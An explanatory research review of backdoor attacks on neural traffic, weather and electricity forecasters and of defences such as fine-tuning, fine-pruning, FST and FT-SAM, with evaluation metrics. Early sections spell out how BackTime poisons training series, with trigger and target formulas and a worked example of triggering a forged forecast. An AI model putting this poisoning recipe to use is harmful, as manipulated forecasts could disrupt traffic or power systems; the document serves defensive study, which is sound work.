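# Removing backdoors from neural forecasting models: fine-tuning, pruning and activation-based defences

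## What is a backdoor in a forecasting model, and what can a defender do about it?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a machine-learning model, usually by tampering with its training data. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an output that the attacker chose in advance. Researchers first studied backdoors mainly in image classifiers, where a simple white patch in the picture can change the predicted label. More recently they have shown the same weakness in forecasting models, which are neural networks that predict traffic, weather or electricity demand from recent measurements.

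A backdoor in a forecasting model is dangerous because people act on the forecasts. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the first work to plant a backdoor in a multivariate forecaster, gives the example of cities that time their traffic lights by predicted traffic. A manipulated forecast there could cause congestion. *Mind the Intention* (2026) designs a backdoor for the forecasts that guide power distribution networks. In both settings the training data come from many scattered sensors, so an attacker may be able to alter some of the data without accessing the model.

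### The forecasting task

A multivariate time series is a table of numbers in which each row is a moment and each column, or channel, is one measured quantity. PEMS03, a traffic dataset used in much of this research, has 358 channels, each for one road sensor in California, and 26,208 rows at five-minute intervals, covering 91 days. Two other common test sets are Weather, with 21 channels, and ETTm1, which records data from electricity transformers, with 7.

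Let X be the table and X[a:b] its rows from a up to, but not including, b. A forecaster is a network that takes the L rows before time t, the history X[t−L:t], and predicts the next H rows, the future X[t:t+H]. Backdoor studies usually use L = H = 12. On PEMS03, the forecaster then takes one hour of traffic from all 358 sensors and predicts the next hour for each.

The developer makes training examples by sliding a frame along the table one row at a time. Each position gives one window, which contains a history and the future that followed it. The first 60% of PEMS03, which is normally used for training, gives about 15,700 windows. Training then adjusts the network to reduce its average error over these windows. This error can be measured as mean absolute error, which averages the distances between predicted and true values, or as mean squared error, which averages the squares of those distances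 and so gives large misses more weight. The BackTime code uses a compromise, smooth L1 loss, which squares small errors and takes the absolute value of large ones.

The loss function determines what a perfectly trained forecaster would predict. Under squared error, the best forecast for a given history is the mean of the futures that follow such histories in the training data, and under absolute error it is the median. Both losses score real and forged futures the same way. If enough histories with a certain ending are followed by a forged future, that future becomes the accurate prediction and ordinary training will teach the model to make it, so the attacker does not need access to the training code.

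### How BackTime plants the backdoor

The BackTime attacker receives the training series, alters it and passes it on. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the channels. Any set S will do. The default is 30% of them, or about 107 of the 358 sensors in PEMS03.
2. Choose the times. The attacker trains an ordinary forecaster on the clean series, measures its error at every time step and picks the 3% of steps with the highest error.
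3. Overwrite the end of the history. For each chosen time t, the attacker takes the last reading before the trigger as a baseline and replaces the four readings before t with that baseline plus a trigger g: X[t−4:t, S] ← X[t−5, S] + g.
4. Overwrite the start of the future. The next seven readings become the same baseline plus a target pattern p: X[t:t+7, S] ← X[t−5, S] + p.

The second step favours high-error times because of an experiment by Lin and colleagues. They sorted the time steps of PEMS03 into ten groups by a clean forecaster's error, poisoned one group at a time with a simple fixed trigger, and trained a new model on each poisoned dataset. The attack worked best when they poisoned the time steps with the highest error.

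The attacker limits the trigger to 0.2 standard deviations of the data and the target pattern to 0.4 to make the tampering hard to notice. Lin and colleagues tried three target shapes: a cone that rises and falls back (the default), an upward trend, and an up-and-down curve.

This example applies the procedure to one channel of invented traffic counts. The standard deviation is 100 vehicles, the chosen time is t = 100, and the baseline is the reading at step 95, which is 200. The trigger is −0.05, 0.05, −0.05, 0.05 standard deviations, the values Lin and colleagues used in their timing experiment, and the target is a cone of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1.

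| Step | 95 | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 | 105 | 106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real count | 200 | 204 | 209 | 211 | 216 | 220 | 223 | 229 | 232 | 236 | 241 | 245 |
| Poisoned count | 200 | 195 | 205 | 195 | 205 | 210 | 220 | 230 | 240 | 230 | 220 | 210 |

In the window at t = 100, the history (steps 88 to 99) now ends in a slight wobble. The future (steps 100 to 111) now begins with a hump, although the real traffic kept rising. Steps 107 to 111 keep their real values.

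Months later, the forecaster is in service and the attacker wants to use the backdoor when the current count is 350. The attacker makes the next four readings 345, 355, 345 and 355. If the forecaster has learned the association perfectly, it predicts 360, 370, 380, 390, 380, 370, 360, regardless of what the traffic does next. The hump has moved up with the baseline, so the forged forecast continues from the current level of the series. The attacker must choose the trigger before the readings reach the system, so its shape can depend only on earlier data.

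Real backdoors are less exact. Across three forecasting architectures on PEMS03, Lin and colleagues found that poisoning raised the ordinary forecast error (the clean error) from 17.27 to 18.23. The average distance between the forecast and the attacker's target (the target error) was 35.62 for models trained on clean data and given clean inputs, and 17.52 for poisoned models given inputs containing the trigger. Triggered forecasts were therefore about as close to the attacker's target as ordinary forecasts were to the true values.

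Searching the data directly for tampering works poorly. Lin and colleagues trained two anomaly detectors on clean data and ran them on poisoned series from five datasets. The detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People are unlikely to do better by eye, since a plot of traffic counts fluctuates all the time.

### The four attacks used to test defences

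Most of what is known about defending forecasting models comes from *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which tests thirteen defences adapted from classification against four attacks. All four attacks plant a trigger followed by a target pattern, by default at 3% of times and in 30% of channels. They differ mainly in where the trigger comes from.

- Random draws one trigger from a uniform distribution and reuses it at every poisoned time.
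- Manhattan searches the training series for stretches that already resemble the target pattern, measured by the sum of absolute differences, and uses the readings that came just before them as the trigger. The trigger therefore looks like a natural lead-in, though it may exceed the amplitude limit.
- FreqBack-TSF learns a single trigger by optimisation and reuses it everywhere. Nguyen and colleagues built it from FreqBack, an attack on time-series classifiers in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain* (2025), which uses frequency analysis to guide the shape of the trigger.
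- BackTime makes a new trigger for each poisoned time. A graph neural network, which passes information between related channels, reads the six steps before the trigger and outputs a trigger to suit them.

The BackTime attacker trains this trigger generator against a stand-in forecaster. The attacker trains the stand-in on the currently poisoned series, adjusts the generator so that its triggers bring the stand-in's forecasts closer to the target, and repeats both steps. A penalty also pushes each trigger's values to sum to about zero, so that the trigger fluctuates like ordinary noise. The attacker does not need to know the victim's architecture. Lin and colleagues used FEDformer as the stand-in, and the poisoned data also worked on two other models.

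BackTime is harder to detect than Random for a defence that looks for one repeated shape in the histories. In all four attacks, however, the target template stays the same at every poisoned time. Later attacks extend this scheme. The attack in *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) steers hundreds of future steps at once, and TDBA, the attack in *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), delays the target and lets it start at different times on different channels.

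### Why a little poison reaches many windows

A poisoned picture in an image dataset is one training example, but a forged stretch of a time series appears in many training windows because neighbouring windows share most of their rows. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026) state in *The Target Betrays the Trigger* that a modified interval of k steps enters L + H + k − 1 windows. This follows because a window at time t covers the rows from t − L to t + H − 1, so it overlaps an interval of k rows starting at row a whenever t lies between a − H + 1 and a + k + L − 1, a range of L + H + k − 1 values.

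A BackTime event rewrites four trigger steps and seven target steps, so k = 11 and the event appears in 12 + 12 + 11 − 1 = 34 windows. In the traffic example, these run from t = 85 to t = 118. Only the window at t = 100 has the trigger at the end of its history and the whole target at the start of its future. In the next six windows, the full trigger is still in the history, but the number of target steps left in the future falls from six to one. The rest contain the forged steps in other arrangements. At t = 96, for instance, the history is genuine and the forecaster has to predict the trigger as well as the target. At t = 107, both are in the history and the future is genuine again.

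This makes the distinction between poisoned and clean windows unclear. Lin and colleagues use a graded definition for their attack. A window counts as poisoned only if its history contains the entire trigger, and its weight depends on how much of the target remains in its future.

The overlap also makes "3% of times" misleadingly small. That is one event every 33 rows on average, and each event touches 34 windows, so evenly spaced events would leave no training window free of forged values. BackTime's events cluster at hard-to-predict times, so some windows do escape. But each event rewrites eleven rows, so the attack can still forge up to a third of the readings on an attacked channel. Obioma and colleagues measured how crowded such a series becomes by starting from the places where BackTime and TDBA had planted targets and moving a whole number of days away on the same channel. Between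 50% and 72% of the windows they landed on overlapped another poisoning event.

Seventy per cent of the channels contain no forged values, which helps the defender because even a badly contaminated window is mostly genuine. A defence that discards whole windows loses all of that genuine data along with the forged values.

### What the defender holds

Defenders differ in the data they have and in their control over training. A company that buys a finished forecaster may have none of its training data. Du, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks*, assume a defender of this kind who also has a small set of examples known to be clean. Nguyen and colleagues give their fine-tuning defences a clean subset equal to 5% of the training windows, which is nearly 800 windows on PEMS03. A transport agency that trains its own forecaster controls the whole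 training process but may have no data it knows to be clean. Obioma and colleagues assume a defender who has no control over training and has only the untrusted series and basic facts such as the sampling interval and the window lengths. None of these defenders knows the trigger, the target pattern, the poisoned times or the attacked channels.

When a defender can apply a defence depends on what they have access to. For each stage, the last column of the table shows how many of the thirteen defences that Nguyen and colleagues adapted need a clean subset.

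| Stage | What the defender works with | What the defence does | Need a clean subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The poisoned series, often with a first model trained on it | Finds and removes suspect windows | 2 of 3 |
| During training | The poisoned series and control of training | Limits what the model learns from suspect data | 2 of 3 |
| After training | The finished model | Repairs the model by further training or by removing parts of it | 4 of 4 |
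| In use | The deployed model and incoming histories | Flags inputs that seem to contain a trigger | 2 of 3 |

Ten of the thirteen defences need clean data, which is hard to get for time series. Someone can look through a few hundred photographs for odd patches, but checking a few hundred windows of sensor readings takes expertise in the field, and even experts may miss a wobble of 0.2 standard deviations. Windows drawn at random from the received series can't be assumed clean, because the poison reaches so many of them. Trustworthy data has to come from another source, such as a sensor feed that the attacker could not have touched.

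Defences that act while the model is in use do not remove the backdoor, and they are slow. One of them, STRIP, mixes each incoming history with many clean ones and checks whether the forecast changes as much as it should. On PEMS03, it raised the time for 200 forecasts from 2.5 seconds to 278 seconds. Detection was also poor: the best of the three methods averaged 0.551 on the same scale from guessing to perfect. Removing the backdoor is more attractive for a system that must issue a new forecast every few minutes.

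### No list of labels to check

Some of the best-known defences for classifiers cannot run on a forecaster because they need a set of classes to test. Neural Cleanse, from 2019, is the standard example. For each class, it searches for the smallest change to the input that makes the model predict that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, it is probably the attacker's target, and that change approximates the trigger.

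A forecaster outputs real numbers instead of classes, so a defender cannot try every possible target. On PEMS03 the output is 12 × 358 = 4,296 numbers, and the attacker's target could be any shape on any subset of the channels. Rounding each value to one of ten levels would still leave ten million possible patterns for a single channel over seven target steps. Nguyen and colleagues therefore left out of their comparison the defences that must try every label or need to know which label the attacker used.

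Du and colleagues avoid testing every possible target output in image models with continuous outputs, such as those that estimate where a person is looking. They search for a change to the input that makes the model give nearly the same output for every image, without specifying that output in advance. The method is suited to backdoors that produce one fixed output. BackTime adds its target pattern to a baseline, so two triggered forecasts can have the same shape but very different values. A search of this kind would have to subtract the baseline first.

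Du and colleagues also conclude that a backdoor in a regression model, which outputs numbers directly, involves all the units in the last hidden layer, making it harder to find and remove. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a few hidden units can push the attacker's class to the top, and the other units' contributions then stop mattering. A regression model's output is a weighted sum over all these units, sometimes passed through one more function, so every unit affects the result. The evidence comes from gaze and head-pose estimation, but most forecasters also output numbers directly, so the argument is a reason to doubt that removing a handful of units will be enough.

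## How is the trade-off between clean accuracy and backdoor suppression measured?

A defence can fail by leaving the backdoor in place or by making the forecaster too inaccurate to use. Researchers therefore report at least two numbers for each defence, one measured on ordinary inputs and one on inputs that contain the trigger.

### Clean error and target error

Two mean absolute errors measure the trade-off. Clean error is the forecast error on inputs without a trigger. Target error is the distance between forecasts on triggered inputs and the attacker's target, so a low value means the model predicts what the attacker wanted. A good defence raises target error and leaves clean error roughly unchanged.

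A rise in target error can be misleading, however, because a forecaster that has become worse at everything will also miss the attacker's target. Nguyen and colleagues call such cases "false wins". One of their results for TED++, a defence that discards suspicious windows before training, comes close to this. When they applied it to the forecaster TimesNet on Weather data poisoned with the Random attack, target error rose from 12.684 to 32.157, but clean error also rose, from 16.653 to 30.764.

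### A single score for both errors

To penalise false wins, Nguyen and colleagues combine the two errors in the Forecasting Defense Effectiveness Rating (FDER), which they adapted from a score for classifiers. It compares the defended model with the undefended one, meaning the forecaster trained on the same poisoned data with no defence:

- Target gain = 1 − (undefended target error ÷ defended target error)
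- Clean loss = 1 − (undefended clean error ÷ defended clean error)
- FDER = (target gain − clean loss + 1) ÷ 2, where a negative gain or loss counts as zero

Fine-pruning removes little-used units from a network and then trains it further on clean data. On the forecaster FEDformer, with PEMS03 poisoned by BackTime, it raised target error from 10.760 to 21.445 and clean error from 16.093 to 16.408. The target gain is 1 − 10.760/21.445 = 0.498, and the clean loss is 1 − 16.093/16.408 = 0.019. FDER is therefore (0.498 − 0.019 + 1) ÷ 2, or about 0.740.

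A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, because it has no gain and no loss, so scores on this scale are easy to misread. Doubling target error without reducing clean accuracy gives 0.75, and raising it tenfold gives 0.95.

The formula weights both errors equally, so it overrates defences that damage clean accuracy. A method that doubles both target error and clean error scores 0.5, the same as doing nothing, although a traffic agency would much rather have a model with its accuracy intact. The TED++ result above scores 0.573, so FDER reduces but does not remove the credit a defence gets for raising target error by making the model's forecasts worse overall.

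Counting negative values as zero hides some changes. IMS, a defence that learns which units to prune, lowered target error from 9.131 to 8.206 on the forecaster SimpleTM under the BackTime attack on PEMS03, which means the triggered forecasts moved closer to the attacker's target. Clean error also fell, from 17.268 to 16.520, so both terms count as zero and the score is 0.500.

Averaging causes another problem. Nguyen and colleagues mostly report averages over three forecasters, and their average FDER is the mean of three separate scores. Putting the average errors into the formula gives a different answer. The gap is large for PDB, a defence that plants a backdoor of the defender's own during training. These are its results on PEMS03 under the Random attack:

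| Forecaster | Undefended target error | Target error with PDB | FDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEDformer | 14.959 | 25.809 | 0.696 |
| SimpleTM | 19.007 | 117.954 | 0.913 |
| TimesNet | 19.351 | 20.306 | 0.470 |
| Average | 17.772 | 54.690 | 0.693 |

Calculating FDER from the average errors would give about 0.81. SimpleTM accounts for most of the average target error. PDB barely changed target error on TimesNet, but a reader who saw only the average of 54.690 might think it had tripled target error in general. The mean of the scores is a safer summary, but readers need the separate rows to see when a defence works on one forecaster and fails on another.

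### What target error leaves out

Target error measures how far a forecast is from the attacker's target, but not whether the forecast has returned to the truth. In the traffic example from the previous section, the count stood at 350 when the attacker inserted the trigger, and the target was 360, 370, 380, 390, 380, 370, 360. Suppose the real count stays at 350 for all seven steps. The last column of the table shows whether the forecast is closer to the target than to the truth.

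| Forecast on the triggered input | Target error | Error against the true future | Closer to the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the target exactly | 0 | 22.9 | Yes |
| Shows 60% of the hump | 9.1 | 13.7 | Yes |
| Shows 40% of the hump | 13.7 | 9.1 | No |
| Stays at 350 | 22.9 | 0 | No |
| Predicts zero at every step | 372.9 | 350 | No |

A perfect repair has a target error of 22.9 here, while a forecast of zero traffic has 372.9, so a higher target error is better only up to a point. The ideal value is the distance between the target and the real future, which varies with the data and the attack.

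Lin and colleagues noticed that when an attack's target resembles the real future, target error will be low even if the attack has failed. In their experiment on when to poison, they therefore also ran a model trained on clean data on the same poisoned windows and measured the difference between the two models' errors. Evaluating a defence requires the same kind of baseline, the target error of a model that was never poisoned.

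The nearest figure in the BackTime results is 35.62 for PEMS03, the average distance from the target when clean models are given clean inputs. It is only a rough guide, because it leaves out any effect of the trigger on a clean model, and Lin and colleagues used different forecasters from the later study. In the thirteen-defence study, undefended models attacked with BackTime had an average target error of 14.201 on PEMS03. If a perfect repair raised this to 35.62 and left clean error unchanged, FDER would be about 0.80, so a score of 1 is not a sensible goal. The attainable score is lower still where the attack never worked well, because there is less of a backdoor to remove.

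The same figure is a reason to doubt some very high target errors. With PDB, SimpleTM reached 117.954 under the Random attack, more than three times the BackTime baseline. If the target lies about as far from ordinary forecasts in both studies, SimpleTM's triggered forecasts were on average at least 82 away from what a clean model would ordinarily predict, while its clean error was under 18. The attacker no longer gets the chosen future, but the trigger may still make the forecast badly wrong. Checking this would require the error against the true future on triggered inputs (the third column of the table above), which Nguyen and colleagues do not include among their measures.

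Target errors from different datasets are not comparable either, because they carry the units of the data. Even within one dataset, they depend on the attack. Obioma and colleagues tested two further attacks, DEBA-MTS and IFBA, on Electricity, a dataset of power loads with 321 channels. Both planted strong backdoors, yet the undefended target error was 168 for the first and 1,847 for the second. On Weather, a model that hardly responded to the trigger any more had a target error of 85.4. FDER removes the units by dividing one error by another, but the best attainable score still depends on the attack.

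The baseline for clean error also matters, because poisoning can make ordinary forecasts worse. On Electricity, BackTime models in the same study had a mean clean error of 611, against 369 for models trained on clean data. Obioma and colleagues' defence, SafeTime, reduced this to 434, which is 29% lower than the undefended models and 18% higher than the clean ones. Both comparisons are useful, but FDER uses only the undefended model, and its score does not improve when a defence lowers clean error.

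### The implanted effect

Obioma and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of all pairs of a triggered test window and an attacked channel on which the attack succeeds. The attack succeeds on a pair if, over the steps that the target covers, the forecast is closer in mean absolute error to the attacker's target than to the true continuation. A tie counts as a failure.

A forecast can land near the target by chance, even without the trigger. The implanted effect is therefore a model's success rate with the trigger minus its success rate without it. It can be slightly negative, which means that the trigger, if it has any effect, moves forecasts away from the target. For BackTime, averaged over five datasets and six forecasters, the success rate was 0.795 with the trigger and 0.151 without it, so the implanted effect was 0.644. For TDBA, the attack with delayed targets, the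 rates were 0.540 and 0.355, so the effect was only 0.185.

These numbers are comparable across datasets, unlike target error. They also have a baseline, which target error lacks, because Obioma and colleagues trained forecasters on the unpoisoned series and gave them the same triggers. Even these clean models had an "implanted" effect of 0.115 for BackTime and 0.207 for TDBA.

A clean model also reacts to a trigger, because the trigger changes the most recent readings and a forecaster is supposed to respond to those. If a certain wobble tends to come before a rise in ordinary traffic, a clean model will predict a rise when it sees one. A defence that restores normal behaviour can't be expected to remove this response, so a repaired model with an effect of 0.1 under BackTime may have no backdoor left. For TDBA, the poisoned models had a slightly smaller average effect than the clean ones,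 so the measure can't show that this attack implanted much of a backdoor.

Unlike target error, the implanted effect has the weakness of depending on a sharp cut-off. In the traffic example, a repair that reduces the hump from 60% to 40% changes the attack from a success to a failure, although the forecast is still pulled towards the attacker's target. Target error rises only modestly, from 9.1 to 13.7. The cut-off also fails to identify useless forecasts, since a prediction of zero traffic is closer to the truth than to the target and counts as a failed attack. The implanted effect therefore still has to be read together with clean error, and preferably with target error too.

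### The thirteen-defence study

Nguyen and colleagues ran their comparison on PEMS03, Weather and ETTm1, keeping 20% of each series for validation and 20% for testing. They combined the four attacks from the previous section with three forecasters that work quite differently:

- FEDformer is a Transformer, a network that weighs the relevance of each part of its input to every other part. It separates trends from seasonal movements and does some of its work on frequencies instead of time steps.
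- TimesNet finds the main periods in a series, folds the series into a two-dimensional grid and processes the grid much as an image network would.
- SimpleTM is a lightweight model that breaks each channel into slow and fast components and then relates the channels to each other.

Clean error and target error apply to the ten defences that act before deployment. Each defence has 36 results, from three datasets, three forecasters and four attacks.

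Nguyen and colleagues adapted the methods from classification by changing existing code as little as they could. They replaced accuracy with mean absolute error and classification losses with forecasting losses. Some defences examine one class at a time, so for these they grouped windows with similar hidden activations and treated each group as a class. A poor result in this study can therefore mean either that the idea behind a defence does not suit forecasting or that this adaptation of it does not.

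Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation (NAD) all received the same 5% of clean windows, but the amount of tuning differed by method. The table lists the settings that Nguyen and colleagues report trying for each of the ten methods.

| Defence | Basic idea | Settings tried | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | Discard windows with outlying activations | 5, 10 or 20 groups | 3 |
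| TED, TED++ | Discard windows whose neighbours change oddly from layer to layer | 5, 10 or 20 groups | 3 each |
| Fine-tuning | Train further on clean windows | None reported | 1 |
| Fine-pruning | Remove inactive units, then fine-tune | Stop when validation error has risen by 1%, 10% or 20%; remove 1% or 5% of units per round | 6 |
| NAD | Fine-tune while imitating a fine-tuned copy | Four scalings of the imitation term | 4 |
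| IMS | Learn which units to prune | Three limits on input changes | 3 |
| ABL | Find windows that the model learns quickly, then unlearn them | None reported | 1 |
| PDB | Plant a backdoor of the defender's own | Three loss weights; three output shifts | 9 |
| ESTI | Separate suspect windows by loss and trap them in another model | None reported | 1 |

### Who picks the settings?

Nguyen and colleagues write that they use the "best-performing setting" for Spectral. For the other methods, they list the options but do not say how they chose between them. If "best-performing" refers to target error or FDER, the choice relied on information that a real defender does not have, since computing target error requires knowing both the trigger and the target.

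Clean error is a poor guide to the strength of a defence, although a defender could compute it on trusted windows. In fine-pruning, for example, allowing a 20% loss of clean accuracy permits much more pruning than allowing a 1% loss. A defender who compared the two settings on clean error alone would usually choose the gentler one, which may leave more of the backdoor in place.

Choosing each method's best result after seeing the scores also favours methods with more settings. Suppose all the settings of a method are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, following a normal distribution. The best of three scores will then be, on average, about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of nine about 1.5. Small differences between defences therefore deserve little weight. For example, on PEMS03 under BackTime, fine-pruning scores 0.623 and plain fine-tuning 0.594,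 but fine-pruning had six attempts and fine-tuning had one.

The objection casts doubt on the moderate successes, because a defender who has to choose settings blindly may do worse than the published figures. Nguyen and colleagues use the thirteen methods as competitors for their own defence, TimeGuard, so tuning them generously would make the comparison stricter and the failures more convincing. Spectral, for example, had the best of its three settings and still averaged only 0.539 on PEMS03 under BackTime.

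Obioma and colleagues set aside the last 5% of the poisoned training windows and used them to choose settings for most of their comparison methods. They ran each of these methods at the strongest setting that kept ordinary forecast error on those windows within 5% of the undefended model's. A defender could follow this rule, since it uses neither the test data nor the success of the attack. For fine-pruning, some combinations of dataset and forecaster had no pruning level that met the limit, and the published average leaves them out.

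## Does further training on clean data erase the backdoor?

Fine-tuning is the simplest way to repair a trained forecaster. The defender keeps the poisoned model's weights and trains it further on the clean subset with the ordinary forecasting loss. This procedure doesn't target the trigger directly, but the defender hopes the model will stop responding to it because the new examples never reinforce that response.

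Fine-tuning on clean data only partly removes backdoors from forecasters. In the thirteen-defence study, it raised target error under every attack, but on PEMS03 under BackTime the error rose only from 14.2 to 18.2, compared with roughly 35 for a model with no backdoor. A forecaster with two weights shows why the backdoor response can fade so slowly.

### A forecaster with two weights

Suppose a forecaster predicts one future reading as

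prediction = a·x + b·r

Here x is the latest reading, in standard deviations from the average, and r is the output of a trigger detector somewhere inside the network, which equals 1 when the full trigger is present and is close to 0 otherwise. The weight a is used for ordinary forecasting, and b is the backdoor. In the traffic example the hump peaks 40 vehicles above the baseline, so b is 0.4 standard deviations.

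Fine-tuning lowers the mean squared error over the clean windows by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. With y as the true future, the gradient for b is

−2 × average of r·(y − a·x − b·r)

Every term in the gradient contains r, so if r is exactly zero on all the clean windows, the gradient is zero and b never changes, however long the training runs. The trigger still adds 40 vehicles to the forecast, even if ordinary forecasts are perfect.

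In practice the detector probably responds faintly to some clean windows. Suppose the average of r² over those windows is 0.001, a is already correct, and real futures are unrelated to r. The gradient is then 2 × 0.001 × b, so with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies b by 0.9998. After 1,000 steps, about 82% of b is left (0.9998^1000), and the hump is still 33 vehicles high. Halving b takes about 3,500 steps, and reducing it to a tenth takes about 11,500.

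The toy makes several assumptions that real forecasters break:

- Real futures may depend on r, because an ordinary wobble can carry information about what comes next. In that case b settles at the response that the clean data support instead of at zero.
- The detector is fixed here, but fine-tuning a whole network also changes the weights inside it, which could weaken the backdoor faster.
- The toy uses plain gradient descent. Forecasters usually train with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a weak but steady gradient can move b much faster. A gradient of exactly zero still does nothing.

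Weight decay, a common option that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, reduces b even when r is zero. It also shrinks a, but training on the clean windows restores only a. With a decay coefficient of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, b would fall to 37% of its original value after 1,000 steps. At the learning rate of 0.0001 that Nguyen and colleagues use for fine-tuning, b would still be at 99.9% after the same number of steps.

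*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result in a real network. Zhu and colleagues took an image classifier with a backdoor from the Blended attack, which mixes a fixed picture faintly into each poisoned image, and fine-tuned it for 100 passes over 5% of the clean training images. The attack's success rate fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. (The match with the toy's 82% is a coincidence.) The weights in the last convolutional layer barely changed. Gradients were small throughout that layer, and no larger for the units most closely tied to the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the model already fitting clean images well, which leaves little for further training on them to correct.

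### Learning rate, number of steps and clean data

A defender can adjust three things, and each affects both errors.

| Control | Effect of an increase on target error | Effect of an increase on clean error |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Rises faster, as the trigger response fades sooner | Can rise, because large steps disturb weights that ordinary forecasts need |
| Number of steps | Rises slowly | May fall at first, then rises as the model memorises a small subset |
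| Amount and variety of clean data | Can rise, because more windows partly activate the detector | Falls, or rises less |

In the toy model, the learning rate and the number of steps matter only through their product, so ten times the rate has the same effect as ten times the steps. But a and b share a step size, and a limits how large it can be. If x has a mean square of 1, a step size of 1 or more makes a overshoot so far that it never settles. Errors in a shrink about a thousand times faster than b does.

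In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned image classifiers at three learning rates. When the attacker had poisoned few images, the higher rates defended slightly better against the Blended attack but reduced accuracy by more than Min and colleagues considered acceptable.

Fine-tuning in the forecasting experiments probably made few updates. On PEMS03 the clean subset holds about 785 windows, or 13 updates per pass with batches of 64. Nguyen and colleagues report 50 passes for neural attention distillation on the same windows. If plain fine-tuning ran equally long, it made about 650 updates, compared with roughly 24,600 in the original training. Adam rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one update, so at a learning rate of 0.0001 each weight could move by about 0.065 in total. That would leave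 at least five-sixths of the toy model's b. A real network spreads the trigger response over many weights, so small changes in all of them can add up to a larger change in the response.

The variety of the clean data matters as much as the quantity. Fine-tuning on a subset recorded only at night does nothing to keep rush-hour forecasts accurate. To remove the backdoor, the subset needs windows in which wobbles that partly resemble the trigger are followed by the true traffic values. Backdoors may therefore be easier to remove from forecasting models than from image classifiers, since a four-step wobble of 0.2 standard deviations is common in traffic data, while a white square in the corner of a photograph is rare. No experiment has tested this directly, and Nguyen and colleagues kept the subset at 5% throughout.

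A defender can track clean error during fine-tuning on trusted windows held out from training. The held-out windows should come from a separate stretch of time, because neighbouring windows share 23 of their 24 rows and a random split would test the model on data it had just seen.

### Stronger versions for image classifiers

By 2023, researchers working on classifiers had started to change the fine-tuning objective itself. Zhu and colleagues' method, FT-SAM, uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that keep the error low even when they are slightly perturbed. Each update has two parts:

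1. Find the small change to the weights that most increases the error on a batch of clean images.
2. Compute the gradient at the changed weights, and use it to update the original ones.

The method chooses the weight vector w that minimises the maximum of L(w + ε) over changes ε, where L is the loss on clean data. The sum of (εᵢ/wᵢ)² has a fixed limit, so large weights can change more than small ones. Zhu and colleagues chose this limit because units with large weights tended to be the ones involved in the backdoor.

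The FT-SAM experiments covered ten attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and gave the defender 5% of the clean training images. The average attack success rate was 95.7% with no defence, 38.8% after plain fine-tuning and 2.5% after FT-SAM. Accuracy on clean images was between 91% and 93% in all three cases. The results of plain fine-tuning varied widely between attacks. It reduced the success rate of one simple patch attack to 1.7% but left that of LF, an attack with a less visible trigger, at 93.9%.

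FT-SAM still works only if the detector responds to some clean data. In the two-weight forecaster, if r is exactly zero on clean windows, changing b has no effect on the clean error, so the first part of the update doesn't change b, and the gradient for b in the second part is zero.

Min and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning worked against most attacks when at least 10% of the training images were poisoned, but failed when the share was 5% or less. They attribute this to differences in the features, the numbers a network computes just before its final layer. With 10% poison, images with the trigger formed a separate cluster, which a small change to the final layer could reassign. With 1%, those images were mixed in with genuine images of the attacker's class, so fine-tuning had to change the features themselves.

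Their method, feature shift tuning (FST), forces such a change. It replaces the final layer's weights with random ones and then trains the whole network on clean data to minimise

classification loss + α × (new final-layer weights · old final-layer weights)

The dot is an inner product, which is large when the new weights point in the same direction as the old ones. The coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty, and the new weights must have the same length as the old. Since the final layer can't return to its old weights, the features have to change to fit the new ones.

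The table compares this with simpler strategies on CIFAR-10, averaged over four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

| Strategy | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.9 | 94.7 |
| Train only the final layer | 90.9 | 94.4 |
| Train everything (plain fine-tuning) | 74.4 | 92.6 |
| Randomise the final layer, then train everything | 52.6 | 93.6 |
| Randomise and freeze the final layer, then train the rest | 15.1 | 91.8 |
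| FST | 0.4 | 93.3 |

FST left an average attack success rate of 0.52% across all 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10. It needed only ten passes over the data and still worked with 50 clean images. Accuracy fell more on Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes, dropping from 85.2% to 79.7%. Min and colleagues also tested a simplified version of FT-SAM on the same 19 combinations, using 2% clean data, and it left an average success rate of 22.1%. The earlier figure of 2.5% therefore depended at least partly on more clean data, heavier poisoning or details of the implementation.

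FST might behave oddly on a forecaster. In the two-weight example, its penalty gives b a gradient even when r is always zero, which plain fine-tuning cannot do. But fitting the clean windows keeps a near its old value, so the length constraint keeps b about as large as before instead of letting it shrink to zero, and the penalty is lowest when b has the opposite sign. The trigger would then produce a dip of 40 vehicles instead of a hump. This would be harmless in a classifier, where the attacker's class only needs to score below another class. In a forecaster the prediction is still wrong, yet the dip would score better on target error than a normal forecast. A real network's features would also change during tuning, so this example doesn't show that FST will fail, but it is a reason to test the method carefully.

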